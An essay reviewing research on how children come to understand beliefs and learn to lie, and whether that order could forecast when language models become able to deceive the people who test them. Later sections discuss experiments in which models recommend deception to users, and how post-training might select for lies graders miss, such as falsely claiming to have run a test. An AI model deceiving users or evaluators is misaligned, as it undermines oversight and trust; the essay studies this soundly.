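# Why children's developmental order may not predict how deception emerges in AI models

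## What order do children follow, and what would it predict for models?

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and knowledge to others and to use these to predict what they will do. Children acquire it piece by piece, mostly between the ages of two and nine. They learn to lie over the same years, starting with simple denials they can't maintain when asked a follow-up question and progressing to accounts they can keep consistent through several. Developmental psychologists connect the two because lying means trying to give someone else a false belief, which seems to require some idea of what a belief is.

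Developers would like to know in advance when a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, will become able to deceive the people who test it. If reasoning about others' beliefs has to come before deception, tests of that reasoning would give developers warning. This inference is based on how children develop, but the evidence on children is less clear-cut than the textbook account.

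### What children understand about other minds, and when

Psychologists measure theory of mind chiefly with the false-belief task, which asks where someone will look for an object that another person moved while they were away. Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced it in 1983 with a story about a boy named Maxi, who puts some chocolate in a cupboard and goes off to play. While he is away, his mother moves it to a drawer. Children are then asked where Maxi will look for the chocolate when he comes back. To answer correctly, they must set aside their own knowledge that it is in the drawer and say that Maxi will look in the cupboard, because he did not see the move. None of the 3- to 4-year-olds in Wimmer and Perner's experiment answered correctly, compared with 57% of 4- to 6-year-olds and 86% of 6- to 9-year-olds.

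Children who fail rarely answer at random. *Meta-Analysis of Theory-of-Mind Development* (Wellman, Cross and Watson, 2001) reports that younger children often insist Maxi will go to the drawer, where the chocolate really is, as if he knew it was there. To guard against simple confusion, experimenters ask control questions, such as where the chocolate is now, and often leave out children who get those wrong. In a common variant, the child looks inside a crayon box, finds candies, and then has to say what someone who has never opened the box will think is in it.

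By the late 1990s researchers disagreed about whether such results reflected children's understanding or the design of the test. Some argued that the story was needlessly hard, and that 3-year-olds do better when the experimenter presents the move as a trick on Maxi or makes his state of mind more noticeable. To resolve this, Wellman and colleagues pooled 178 studies with 591 test conditions. Age, country and four features of the task together accounted for 55% of the variation in results, so the design of the test did matter. But in every version of the task and across countries, children went from below-chance to above-chance answers during the preschool years, and Wellman and colleagues concluded that children's understanding of belief really changes at that age.

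A first-order belief is a belief about the world, and a second-order belief is a belief about another person's belief. *It takes one to know one* (Yeter, Kooi and colleagues, 2025) used a story that separates the two. Kevin puts a chocolate bar in a drawer. His sister Marieke moves it to a toy box, not noticing that Kevin sees her through the window. Later, while both children are out of the room, their mother finds the bar and moves it to the TV stand. The correct answer to "Where will Kevin look?" is the toy box, because he last saw the bar there. The correct answer to "Where does Marieke think Kevin will look?" is the drawer, because she doesn't know he was watching. A child who tracks only where the bar is will answer "the TV stand" both times, so the experimenter can tell from the answers how far the child's reasoning went.

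Yeter and colleagues report that children begin to understand first-order false beliefs between the ages of four and five, and second-order false beliefs between five and nine. They tested 128 Dutch-speaking children with a mean age of nine; 88% answered the question about Kevin correctly, and 81% answered the question about Marieke correctly.

False belief is one step in a longer sequence. In 2004 Henry Wellman and David Liu published a scale of five tasks in order of difficulty. Children first understand that two people can want different things, then that two people can hold different beliefs about something nobody has checked. Next comes knowledge access, the understanding that a person who has not looked inside a box does not know what it holds, even if the child does. False belief comes fourth, and hidden emotion, the understanding that someone can feel sad but look cheerful, comes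 last.

Lying also draws on executive function, a set of mental control skills, chiefly inhibitory control (holding back a ready response) and working memory (keeping information in mind). The truth tends to come to mind by itself, so a child who wants to lie has to hold it back and then keep both the truth and the lie in mind while talking.

### From bare denials to lies that hold up

*A Dynamic Epistemic Logic with Lying and Theory of Mind Limitations*, a formal treatment of reasoning about beliefs, uses a common definition of lying, in which a person says something they believe to be false and intends someone else to believe it. Intention is the main difficulty in applying this definition to very young children, who cannot report their intentions reliably.

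Psychologists use the temptation resistance paradigm to elicit lies in the laboratory. An experimenter puts a toy out of sight, tells the child not to peek, and then leaves the room or turns away. In most samples, the majority of children peek. The experimenter then asks whether the child peeked, and the research team can check whether a denial is true. Talwar and Lee (2008), in *Social and Cognitive Correlates of Children's Lying Behavior*, ran this procedure with children between three and eight years old. Most peeked and later lied about it.

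Talwar and Lee proposed that lying develops through three levels. Primary lies are the earliest false statements, such as a toddler's "no" to the question about peeking, which the toddler may or may not intend anyone to believe. Secondary lies are deliberate. Talwar and Lee tie them to first-order belief, because the child understands that the experimenter saw nothing and can come to believe that nothing happened. Tertiary lies are lies the child keeps up under questioning. Talwar and Lee tie them to second-order belief, because the child has to work out what the experimenter would expect an honest child to know.

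Lie maintenance means keeping later statements consistent with an earlier lie. Psychologists also call it semantic leakage control, because a child who fails at it reveals something only a peeker could know. Trum, in McGill University's *Reporter*, describes a child who denies looking at the toy, guesses that it is a red dog, and explains, "Because I saw it!" Williams (2015), in *The Development of Lie-telling*, reports that in an earlier experiment by Talwar and Lee, only 16% of 3-year-olds controlled this kind of leak, compared with 60% of 7-year-olds. An experiment by Ahern and colleagues, which Williams also describes, shows the same gap when children have no motive to deceive. They rewarded children with a sticker for naming the wrong thing in a picture, such as saying "bird" for a fish. Children of two and a half could say the false word when an adult prompted them, but they couldn't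 stick to it over further questions until they were about three and a half.

Researchers disagree about the ages at which children reach the three levels. Yeter and colleagues put secondary lies at three to four years and tertiary lies at six to eight. *Peeking and lying in the temptation resistance paradigm in 2.5-year-olds* (Białecka-Pikul, Białek and colleagues, 2022) puts secondary lies at four to seven and tertiary lies at over seven. A child of three and a half who denies peeking would therefore count as a deliberate liar under the first set of ages, but might not be lying at all under the second.

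The evidence for pairing each level with a kind of belief consists mostly of correlations within single samples. Talwar and Lee found that children's first false denials correlated with first-order belief understanding and with inhibitory control. To study polite lies, Williams gave 79 children aged 6 to 12 a disappointing present and asked whether they liked it. Those who kept up the pretence through further questions scored higher on second-order false belief. But Prodan, Moldovan and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretive Diversity Understanding, Parental Practices, and Contextual Factors*, describe the usual pairing of lies and beliefs and call the results behind it mixed.

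### How closely lying follows belief understanding

*Lying and Theory of Mind* (Lee and Imuta, 2021) combined 81 studies of 7,826 children aged 2 to 14 and found a correlation of r = .23 between lying and theory of mind. *Theory of mind, executive function, and lying in children* (Sai, Shang and colleagues, 2021) combined 47 papers with 5,099 participants aged 2 to 19 and found that lying correlated with theory of mind at r = .17 and with executive function at r = .13.

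These correlations are small. With a correlation of 0, knowing one score doesn't help predict the other, and with a correlation of 1, it determines the other exactly. The square of the correlation is the share of variation that the two measures have in common, which is about 5% for .23, 3% for .17 and less than 2% for .13. If both scores follow the usual bell curve and their correlation is .23, the child with the better theory of mind will also be the more advanced liar in about 57 out of 100 randomly drawn pairs of children, compared with 50 by chance.

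Small correlations do not by themselves refute a developmental order. Many studies score theory of mind with one or two pass-or-fail questions, and such crude measures pull correlations towards zero. Also, if lying required some grasp of belief but nearly every child in a sample already had it, differences in that grasp would not predict who lies. Zhao, Shang and colleagues (2021), in *A Longitudinal Study of the Relations Between Theory of Mind*, offer this as a possible reason why an earlier long-term study by Talwar and colleagues, whose children were already over four and a half at the first test, found no relation at all. Still, the pooled correlations are too small to predict with any confidence whether a particular child lies from that child's score on belief tasks.

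Lee and Imuta also found the connection strongest when children maintain a lie and weakest when they lie spontaneously. Sai and colleagues similarly found that executive function correlates more strongly with maintaining a lie than with telling the first one. Both results fit the idea that sustaining a deception takes much more skill than a bare denial. Lee and Imuta's finding that lying is more closely related to first-order than to second-order belief fits less well, because the three-level account assigns the hardest lies to second-order belief.

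None of this establishes which abilities develop first. That requires following the same children over time, as Zhao and colleagues did with 97 preschoolers in eastern China. The children were 46 months old on average at the start and were tested three times, about four months apart. The researchers measured lying with a hide-and-seek game. The child hid a sticker under one of two cups while the experimenter's eyes were shut. The experimenter then asked where it was and always guessed the cup the child indicated. If the child pointed to the empty cup, the child kept the sticker. Each child played ten rounds and received a score from 0 to 10. The researchers also used a Chinese version of Wellman and Liu's scale, which replaced the hidden-emotion question with one about how someone with a mistaken belief will feel. They measured inhibitory control, working memory and vocabulary as well.

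| | First test | Second test | Third test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean age in months | 46 | 51 | 54 |
| Lies told, out of 10 | 4.55 | 6.21 | 8.43 |
| Passed: different desires | 91% | 97% | 99% |
| Passed: different beliefs | 79% | 94% | 92% |
| Passed: knowledge access | 33% | 60% | 89% |
| Passed: false belief | 10% | 30% | 51% |
| Passed: emotion from a mistaken belief | 34% | 51% | 65% |

The first column alone is hard to reconcile with a strict sequence. Only one child in ten passed the false-belief question, but the children lied in nearly half of all rounds. Even if every child who passed had lied in all ten rounds, they would have contributed only about one point to the average of 4.55, so more than three-quarters of the lies came from children who failed. The scores also varied almost as widely as a ten-round game allows (the standard deviation was 4.56), which means that most children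 lied either nearly every time or hardly ever. A sizeable group therefore lied consistently without passing the test that is supposed to come first.

Zhao and colleagues then tested whether a child's abilities at one test predicted more lying at the next, after controlling for the child's earlier lying, age and vocabulary. Understanding that people have different desires predicted more lying four months later (p = .012). Between the second and third tests, the results for knowledge access and inhibitory control were in the same direction but narrowly missed the conventional threshold of p = .05 (p = .056 and .063, respectively). Neither false-belief understanding nor working memory predicted later lying.

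The positive findings are weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. At the first test 91% of the children already understood different desires, so the clearest result depends on the nine or so who did not. Zhao and colleagues attribute the missing effect of false belief to the children's youth, since so few passed that test. That is plausible, but results on the desires question were just as lopsided, with nearly all the children passing, and it still produced an effect. The game is also open to a sceptical reading, because a child who notices that pointing to the empty cup wins stickers can repeat the trick without thinking about what the experimenter believes.

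Wang, Gao and Shao (2024), in *Earlier false belief understanding predicts later lie-telling behavior in preschool children*, found the opposite with nearly the same design. They tested 104 Chinese children three times, four months apart, with the same kind of hide-and-seek game. These children were about eight months older at the start than those in Zhao and colleagues' study (mean age 54 months). The researchers also measured false belief with two tasks worth up to four points, where Zhao and colleagues had used one pass-or-fail item. Earlier false-belief understanding predicted later lying after the researchers controlled for age, verbal ability, inhibitory control and family background, but earlier lying did not predict later false-belief understanding.

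The two studies may both be right. Around age four, simpler insights, such as what the other player wants and whether she has seen the hiding place, could be enough for children to start lying, and understanding false belief could make them better at it some months later. Training experiments support part of this. The Association for Psychological Science's *Understanding Others' Thoughts Enables Young Kids to Lie* describes one in which researchers used hide-and-seek to find children who had not yet begun to lie, then taught them about mental states. The children started to deceive, and according to Wang and colleagues they were still doing so a month later. Learning about minds can therefore lead children to lie, but the children in Zhao and colleagues' study who lied while failing the false-belief question suggest that such teaching isn't necessary.

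### Lies at two and a half

Lying starts earlier still. Parents report lies from children of about two and a half. Very few children that age pass an explicit false-belief task, in which the child must answer a direct question about what somebody thinks or will do. Williams tested 65 children aged two and a half to three and a half with the peeking procedure, and 29% lied. The liars did better than the truth-tellers on inhibitory control and planning, but no better on theory of mind. She also describes a 1991 experiment by Hala and colleagues in which most 3-year-olds pointed to a false location to mislead someone about a treasure, while 80% of the same age group had difficulty with a false-belief task.

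The evidence is mixed. In a dissertation at the University of Hamburg, Klafka found that spontaneous lying in 3-year-olds was related to false-belief understanding. Białecka-Pikul and colleagues, who had one of the largest samples at this age, doubt that the youngest children counted as liars are really lying.

Białecka-Pikul and colleagues tested 252 Polish children at the age of two and a half. Only 89 (35%) peeked. Of those, 24 lied: half said "no" when the experimenter asked whether they had peeked, and half stayed silent and then claimed not to know what was in the box. Surprisingly, 65 of the 163 children who did not peek said that they had. Among the children who gave a plain yes or no, 68% of the peekers said "yes", but so did 52% of the non-peekers. So at this age, children's answers depended only weakly on whether they had peeked. The researchers think that many toddlers tend to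 say "yes" to adults, and that peekers who say "no" often do so with just as little thought. Unlike Williams, they found no difference in inhibitory control between peekers who lied and peekers who told the truth.

In 1909, Clara and William Stern called such utterances pseudo-lies, meaning false statements that express a mistake or a wish. A toddler's "no" may mean something like "I wish I hadn't". If so, a weaker version of the textbook order still holds, because the child's first deliberate lie comes later than the first false denial. But the order then depends on which false statements researchers agree to call lies, and they cannot settle that from the statement alone, because a false "no" sounds the same whether or not the child is trying to mislead.

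The same doubt applies, less strongly, to the sticker game. Children who lie in nearly every round to win a prize are behaving strategically, whatever they understand about belief, and their lies are hard to explain as wishful thinking. So toddlers who blurt out the wrong word do not fully account for the gap between lying and passing explicit false-belief tests.

### The forecast for models

A language model acquires its abilities in two stages. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large corpus. In post-training, developers train it further on instructions, preferences or rewards, which turns a text predictor into an assistant or agent. During training, developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, and researchers can test a checkpoint much as a psychologist tests a child at one age. Testing a series of checkpoints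 from the same training run is the nearest equivalent to following one child over several years. Comparing finished models of different sizes is more like testing a class of 3-year-olds and a class of 5-year-olds on the same day.

If models followed the textbook order, they would first start to pass belief tests, either as training continued or as developers built more capable models. They would then begin to lie, but so clumsily that a follow-up question would expose them. Once they could also handle beliefs about beliefs, they would lie well and stay consistent through a long exchange. Developers could therefore use belief tests as an early warning. They would not need to worry much about deception until a model began to pass the tests, and would then have some time to prepare before its lies became hard to catch.

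The premise behind this forecast, that successful lying requires theory of mind, still appears in *A Dynamic Epistemic Logic with Lying and Theory of Mind Limitations*, which supports it with experiments in which children who were better at lying also did better on belief stories. That association is much weaker than a requirement, and the forecast needs something close to one. For a belief test to serve as a warning, nearly every individual that can deceive must already have passed it, so it is not enough that children on average pass one test at a younger age than another.

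Such a warning would have failed for the children in Zhao and colleagues' study. At 46 months, the false-belief question would have flagged a tenth of the children, but the other children told most of the lies. The simpler steps on the scale would have done no better. Nearly all the children understood different desires, so a warning based on that step would have flagged almost everyone, including the honest ones.

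To test the forecast on models, researchers need to measure fluent lying and reliable belief reasoning separately. A fluent lie is a well-formed, plausible statement that is false and that the model has the information to know is false. This definition doesn't depend on how the model came to produce the statement, which avoids the long-running dispute over intention in the study of toddlers. Reliable belief reasoning means giving the right answer about what someone believes, whether the belief is true or false and however the question is worded. Reliability matters because it is easy to pass a single false-belief story for the wrong reasons, and models' scores on such stories can shift with small changes of wording.

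A model that produces false statements before it can pass belief tests would contradict the textbook story, but it would not differ much from children, since many 3-year-olds do the same. Lie maintenance is a better place to look for a real difference, because it appears late in childhood and is the facet of lying that Lee and Imuta found most closely related to theory of mind. It is common for a 3-year-old to say "no" and then name the toy, but it would be rare for one to keep a false account consistent through a string of questions while still failing the Maxi story. A model that did so would depart from the order children follow.

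## What sets the order in children, and does model training share it?

A developmental order in one kind of learner is evidence about another only if both share whatever causes the order. Children walk before they read because of how their bodies develop and when they are taught, so there is little reason to expect that order in a learner without a body or schooling. Children also learn to add before they multiply, but this order comes from arithmetic itself, since multiplying whole numbers is repeated addition. It is therefore more likely to hold for other learners.

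At least four causes could explain why children understand desires before beliefs, and why they deny things before they can keep up a lie. The later ability may include the earlier one. The later ability may also require a more mature brain. Children may learn from other people's reactions, which takes years. Or they may encounter easier material first. All four causes operate at once in a child, so it is hard to say how much each contributes. Language models are a useful comparison because their training clearly lacks some of these causes.

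### A belief as a model inside a model

Quillien and Taylor Davies (2026) give a simple example of representing a false belief. Alice and Bob are in a room with an apple on the table, but Bob thinks it is an orange. Alice has to keep track of both the apple and Bob's belief that it is an orange. Psychologists call representing another representation, such as Bob's belief, meta-representation. It lets Alice represent any mistake Bob might make, but it is demanding because she could in principle have to store a second complete model of the world.

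Reasoning about desires may not require a separate description of the world as the other person sees it. Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and colleagues (2026), in *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought*, make this argument precise with memo, a programming language in which cognitive scientists write models of how people reason about one another. To write that someone "thinks" something, a programmer has to spell out the world as that person takes it to be, and this description can itself contain people who think things. "Knows" is much simpler, because it only links the person to a fact that the observer already holds. "Wants" doesn't need a separate description either. To predict what someone who wants broccoli will do, the program uses its one model of the world to work out which action leads to broccoli.

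Chandra and colleagues then removed "thinks" and a related command for observing, and called the smaller language memo-junior. They compared the two languages on a candy box that turns out to hold a pencil. In full memo, a friend who has not looked inside guesses "candy". In memo-junior, the closest a programmer can come to describing the friend's state of mind is to link him to the actual contents, so he guesses "pencil", as 3-year-olds predict. Memo-junior can still model a well-known experiment in which children who preferred crackers gave broccoli to an adult who had shown they liked it.

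If this account is right, the order should apply to any learner, with or without a brain, because the argument depends only on what a belief is. A system that answers correctly about both the apple and Bob's belief about it must somehow represent the two separately. Memo-junior is weaker evidence, because its designers produced the 3-year-old's mistake by removing the part that would prevent it. It shows that the account is coherent, but children's minds could still work differently.

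The usual sequence of tasks is also hard for the account to explain. Children pass the question about different beliefs before the one about knowledge access, and the gap was wide among the youngest children Zhao and colleagues tested. If representing a belief takes a model inside a model and representing knowledge does not, children should pass the knowledge question first. The belief question may be easier than it sounds, because the experimenter tells the child what the other person thinks, and a child who merely repeats it will be right.

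Some psychologists deny that children understand desires before beliefs. They argue that truly understanding either requires seeing things from another person's standpoint, which children can do at about four. They think younger children pass the broccoli test without considering the adult's mind, by taking broccoli to be good for adults and crackers to be good for children. Wicked desires can test this view. Someone who wants to push another child off a swing wants something bad, so children can't make sense of the desire by treating its object as good. If these psychologists are right, children should understand such desires only when they also understand false beliefs.

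Schünemann, Schidelko and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Children understand subjective (undesirable) desires before they understand subjective (false) beliefs*. They told children what a character wanted or believed and later asked them to report it, so the children didn't have to work out how the character would feel. Young children did better on desires than on false beliefs. They found wicked desires no harder than neutral ones, and a child's score on desires did not predict the score on beliefs. These results count against a single ability underlying both.

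The reason for the gap is unsettled. In *Desire, decoupling, and factive mentalizing*, deAlwis notes that people's desires often differ from reality, just as false beliefs do, yet children attribute desires early. deAlwis therefore explains the order by how efficiently the mind can process each kind of state. If that is correct, the order depends partly on how the mind works, and a model that works differently need not follow it.

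Even if beliefs are harder for every learner, that is not enough to support the forecast. If one ability is a component of another, the larger ability cannot come first, but this doesn't determine how long the delay between them will be. In children the delay is a year or more, while in a model it might be too short for any saved checkpoint to reveal. The order is also guaranteed only where the later ability contains the earlier one. Second-order belief contains first-order belief by definition, but a lie involves a belief about the listener only if the liar arrives at it by working out what the listener will think, and a false sentence can be produced in other ways.

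### Growing up and holding back the truth

A second possible cause is the development of executive function, which lying draws on. On the suppression account, children become better liars as they get better at holding back the truth that first comes to mind and keeping track of it, even if they learn nothing new about other people.

Białecka-Pikul and colleagues describe a game in which a child watches a reward go into one of two containers and must then show one of them to a robber, who keeps what he finds. Four-year-olds easily mislead the robber, but 3-year-olds typically point to the full container, possibly because they can't stop themselves from pointing to the place they know is right. Three-year-olds do better in some other deception games. In another experiment that Białecka-Pikul and colleagues cite, 4-year-olds with better inhibitory control were also better at keeping their later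 statements consistent with a denial.

Executive function also matters for understanding beliefs. *Relations between false belief understanding and executive function in early childhood* (Devine and Hughes, 2014) combined 102 studies of 9,994 children aged three to six and found a moderate association between the two. The association was similar across cultures and most measures of executive function, but varied with the type of false-belief task. Early executive function predicted later false-belief understanding, but not the other way around.

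One would expect that asymmetry if executive function came first and made the rest possible. Devine and Hughes favour a combination of two explanations. Children may need self-control to express what they understand, since a child who blurts out where the chocolate really is will fail the test even if she understands what Maxi believes. They may also need it to acquire that understanding, because it is hard to learn from another person's point of view without first setting aside one's own.

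Executive function is an imperfect measure of brain maturation, because practice may also improve it. It changes quickly at this age. Over the eight months of Zhao and colleagues' study, the children's inhibitory control score, which combines slowness with errors, improved by 40%, and the number of digit strings they could repeat rose from 5.4 to 6.5.

The evidence becomes less consistent when children reach second-order belief, which means reasoning about what one person thinks another person believes. Arslan, Hohenberger and Verbrugge (2017), in *Syntactic Recursion Facilitates and Working Memory Predicts Recursive Theory of Mind*, tested 89 Turkish children aged four and a half to almost nine. They propose that a child first answers a question such as "Where does Mary think John will look?" in small steps: John knows where the chocolate is, Mary doesn't know that he knows, Mary remembers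 where he put it, and so Mary expects him to look there. Each step takes up working memory, and the child may lose track. With practice, she merges the steps into one rule. As this account predicts, the best predictor of success was performance on a demanding memory task that required children to process information in sequence.

By contrast, Paine, Pearce and colleagues (2018), in *Late, but not early, arriving younger siblings foster firstborns' understanding*, found that neither inhibition nor working memory was related to second-order belief in 229 Welsh 7-year-olds. However, they tested memory by having children copy a sequence of circles on a screen, while Arslan and colleagues used a listening task. Verbal ability did predict success in the Welsh sample, so the Turkish result may partly reflect language.

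Maturation is the cause that model training most plainly lacks. Developers fix the number of layers and connections before training begins, so a model is full size from the start, and training changes only the strength of the connections. A model can also process the earlier text of a conversation directly, up to its length limit, while a child has to remember what she said. If slow growth in working memory delays children's ability to keep up a lie, nothing in a model's training reproduces that delay.

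The merging of steps that Arslan and colleagues describe is a better candidate for a cause shared by children and models, because it comes from practice. A model can do only a limited amount of computation before each word, but it can work around this limit by writing out intermediate steps. Training could then teach it to manage without them. In that case, reasoning about second-order beliefs might appear late in models too, because of a lack of practice.

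### Is there anything for a model to suppress?

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every possible token a probability, and the program picks one based on those probabilities. If the text so far is a story in which a thief is about to deny a theft, "no" will be likely. Nothing in this procedure requires the model to produce "yes" first and then cancel it. But developers often reward assistants for accurate answers during post-training, which could create something like a habit of answering truthfully that a lie would have to overcome.

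On the suppression account, lying takes extra effort, so people who have to answer at once should tell the truth more often. *Think Before You Lie* (Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which time pressure did make adults more honest in deception games. Yuan and colleagues ran a comparable experiment on models and got the opposite result.

The researchers gave the models dilemmas in which honesty had a downside. In one, a manager praises the user for a teammate's analysis, and correcting the manager will cost the user a raise of between $1,000 and $100,000. The model had to choose between an honest option and a deceptive one, labelled A and B. In one condition, the researchers measured the probabilities of "A" and "B" immediately after the question. In the other, the model first reasoned in writing, either for a set length of one to 64 sentences or with no set length.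 They tested open models from the Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and Olmo 3 families, with 4 billion to 30 billion parameters, and Google's larger Gemini 3 Flash.

When the models had to answer immediately, they favoured honesty about 80% of the time, and less often when honesty meant giving up more. Reasoning made them more honest in every model family. Longer reasoning generally helped more, though its length made little difference for Gemini 3 Flash.

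The content of the reasoning does not fully explain the change. Yuan and colleagues removed the final decision from reasoning written by the largest Gemma model, then had Gemini 3 Flash predict it. Its predictions were right for about 97% of the honest decisions but only 53% of the deceptive ones, which is close to chance. Much of the text read like a balanced list of pros and cons and gave little sign that a deceptive choice would follow.

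Yuan and colleagues think that deceptive answers are unstable. Rewording the dilemma, running the model again or adding random noise to its internal activity turned many deceptive answers into honest ones, but rarely did the reverse. Part of this has a simpler explanation, because a model that is honest four times out of five will usually be honest on a second try, whatever it answered first. Another test is less open to that objection. The researchers took the model's internal states at the end of two lines of reasoning that led to the same answer, and moved gradually from one state to the other. In a Gemma model with 12 billion parameters, the answer stayed the same along all 192 paths between honest states, but along only 161 of 192 paths between deceptive ones. A small Qwen model showed no difference until the researchers added noise.

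Like people, these models seem to default to honesty. But in the experiments with adults, time to think helped people be dishonest, while it made models more honest. That counts against treating a model's reasoning as being like the effort that lets a child hold back the truth.

The comparison is limited because the models recommended deception to a user rather than keeping a secret of their own, so they never had to keep track of both the truth and a lie over several questions. The people in the human studies were adults who could gain by deceiving. Yuan and colleagues also tested only post-trained models, and they leave open whether deceptive answers are fragile because of that training.

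### What other people teach

Children with siblings have more chances to play, quarrel and be misled at home. In *Family correlates of false belief understanding*, a meta-analysis of 93 studies of 3- to 7-year-olds, children with more siblings did modestly better on false-belief tasks, even after the researchers took verbal ability into account. Findings differ on which siblings help.

Ruffman, Perner and colleagues pooled data on 444 English and Japanese children. Children with more older siblings understood false belief better, except among those under three years and two months. Younger siblings made no difference at any age. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Worse Theory of Mind in Only-Children Compared to Children With Siblings*, found nearly the reverse among 109 children in Wuhan. On a scale from 0 to 4, first-born children with a younger sibling averaged 2.08, second-born children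 1.64 and only children 1.32. When they controlled for age, only the gap between first-born and only children was statistically significant.

Paine and colleagues asked whether having a younger sibling helps children understand second-order beliefs. Of the first-born 7-year-olds in their study, 34% of those with a younger sibling passed with full understanding, compared with 18% of those without. The odds of passing were 2.33 times as high, though with a wide margin of error (1.10 to 4.97). Children whose sibling arrived before they turned two did not share this advantage. Only 25% of them passed, even though they had lived with a sibling the longest. So time spent with a sibling can't be all that matters, and the child's age during that time may be important.

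All these studies measure how well children do at a given age, so they don't show whether siblings change the order of the steps or only how fast children take them. They also can't separate the effect of getting caught in a lie from the effects of playing together or talking about feelings.

A child could still plausibly learn from being caught. An adult could point out to the child who said "Because I saw it!" that her words exposed her denial. She could then learn that an adult who saw nothing may still work out the truth from what she says, and next time she may claim to have guessed. Losing a treat or an adult's trust also teaches her what she can lose when a lie fails. Children in the sticker game learned something different, because the experimenter fell for every lie.

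Social surroundings also influence whether children who could deceive do so. *Hai||om children mistrust, but do not deceive, peers with opposing self-interests* describes a game played by children from a community that lived by hunting and gathering until recently. They mistrusted hints from a competitor about as often as urban Western preschoolers did in earlier studies. But they rarely gave misleading hints, whether the game rewarded competition or cooperation.

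In pretraining, the model has no listener to believe a lie or see through it. The text already exists, and if it contains a lie, the model does well by predicting that lie. The corpus contains many scenes in which liars get caught, so the model can learn what tends to follow a lie, but these are other people's lies, and the model learns just as readily from scenes in which the lie succeeds.

Post-training does supply consequences. The model writes an answer, a person or an automatic grader scores it, and the training procedure makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Suppose a model claims to have run a test it never ran. If the grader notices, the score drops, and if not, the claim helps the score. The outcome depends on what information the grader has, much as a child's success in lying depends on what her parent saw. Over many rounds, this could remove clumsy lies and leave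 those that graders miss, which would look like a child's progress from bare denials to lie maintenance. It might even teach the model to represent what the grader believes, because that would help it predict which claims will go undetected.

This is a serious argument for part of the analogy, but models receive the feedback later in their language development than children do. A child receives it while she is still learning to speak, and it shapes her skills as they grow. A model enters post-training already fluent, after reading more human conversation than any person could. Post-training can therefore select among things the model already does well, and the model may never pass through a clumsy stage that developers could observe. Post-training can also change how often a model deceives without changing its abilities, as upbringing may have done for the Hai||om children. Developers decide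 what to reward, so post-training can make honesty a habit, though it could also favour undetected lies.

### Shared surroundings or shared language

Children share a physical world with other people, so they get more from them than rewards and rebukes. A toddler follows her father's gaze to a cup, reaches for it, and discovers that he can't see the ball she has rolled behind the sofa. On this view, words such as "see" and "think" get their meaning from looking and acting alongside others. A model trained only on text learns how people use these words, but it has never looked behind a sofa to check whether a ball is there. Models that also learn from images have something closer to perception, but they still don't look at things together with another person.

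Findings on infants give this argument some support. Zhang and colleagues cite research on where babies look, which suggests that children as young as seven months take account of what another person believes. Psychologists disagree about this interpretation, but if it is right, children begin to understand minds well before they can follow a conversation about them.

The reply is that language carries much of what matters, and several findings with children support this. In *Let's talk*, a study of 117 preschoolers and their parents over 13 months, parents' talk about mental states predicted the children's later false-belief understanding, but their general tendency to see their child as someone with a mind of her own did not.

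Grammar may help too. A sentence such as "Mary said that there was a spider in her cereal" can be true even if the cereal contained only a raisin, so it gives the child a way to put a false claim inside a true statement. Arslan and colleagues cite an experiment in which preschoolers trained on such sentences improved on theory-of-mind tasks, while those trained on other embedded clauses ("the sheep that is pushing a monkey") did not. In their own data, however, children who understood doubly embedded clauses of the second kind tended to do better on second-order belief tasks, so embedding may matter even without a false claim.

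Zhang and colleagues also trained four- and five-year-olds without siblings who had failed false-belief tasks. The children watched animations built around the word "think", and they improved. The training study included only 28 children. The comparison group did ordinary class activities, so some of the gain may have come from the extra attention.

A model's training text contains many sentences about what people say, think and wrongly believe, so a model could also learn about minds through language. But every child in these studies had also spent years seeing, handling things and being with other people. The results indicate that language helps such children understand minds, but they cannot establish that language alone would be enough.

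### Easy material first

If much of this learning comes through language, the order in which that language arrives could matter. Young children hear simpler talk than adults do. Developers usually mix documents of every kind, so a model's training includes both picture-book stories and legal judgments from the start. Some developers change the mixture as training goes on, but seldom in a way that resembles how the language children hear changes as they grow up.

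A learner can also pick up one thing before another because it occurs more often, and shuffling a model's training documents does not change how often things occur. Schünemann and colleagues describe how this might work for desires. Asked why a woman opened a window, most people will say that she wanted more air. They leave out her belief that an open window lets air in, because everyone shares it. Children may learn about desires before beliefs because people's explanations mention desires more often. People presumably write in much the same way, so a model would also see more examples of desires than of beliefs.

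A model could learn to reason about desires before beliefs because of the logical structure that Chandra and colleagues describe, or only because people write about desires more often. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by training one model on ordinary text and another on text that mentions beliefs as often as desires. They cannot control what a child hears in this way.

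## Do language models learn abilities in a fixed order, and is it the children's order?

Children's development can help forecast a model's only if models acquire abilities in a stable order. If every new model learned abilities in a different order, developers could not use earlier training runs to predict the order in the next one. The models' order must also match the children's for the abilities that matter for deception.

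### Simple skills and the tasks that combine them

*What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes that language models learn skills in a stable order during pretraining, that this order is similar across models, and that models learn a task after the simpler tasks it contains. The paper calls this the Implicit Curriculum Hypothesis. The curriculum is implicit because nobody arranges the training text from easy to hard.

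To test the hypothesis, the researchers wrote 53 simple tasks, such as copying a string of letters, turning "run" into "running", translating "hello" into French, naming a country's capital and doing small sums. They then chained simple tasks into 38 composite ones. In one, the model must turn "run" into "RUNNING", which requires changing both the word form and the case. In another, it must translate the Spanish "hola" into English and spell the result backwards. Because the researchers built the composites themselves, they knew which simple tasks each one contained.

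They ran the tasks on about 20 checkpoints per model, using four model families that ranged from 410 million to 13 billion parameters and were trained on quite different texts. They counted a skill as emerging at the first checkpoint where accuracy passed a fixed level, such as 80%. Across 45 pairs of models, the correlation between orders of emergence averaged .81 (1 would mean an identical order), and the lowest was .64. Copying and simple pronoun questions came early, followed by changes of case, changes of word form and translation. Harder reasoning and many of the composite tasks came last.

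The agreement between models depends on how one decides when a model has learned a task. When the researchers used a fraction of each model's own best score instead of a fixed level, the average correlation fell to about .5. They prefer the fixed level because a weak model can quickly reach 80% of a poor best score without being able to do the task. That is reasonable, but the fixed level may exaggerate the evidence for a shared order. Tasks that a model never learned all tie for last in its ranking, so two models can agree partly because the same tasks are too hard for both.

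The evidence that components come first is good but not overwhelming. In 54 of 76 cases, the composite emerged no earlier than either of its components, a count that includes ties. In 19 cases the composite came before one of its components, and in three it came before both. Those three all involve giving a first letter. The published example of that task uses a whole sentence, while the composites use single words, so the component may have been tested in a harder form than the composites require.

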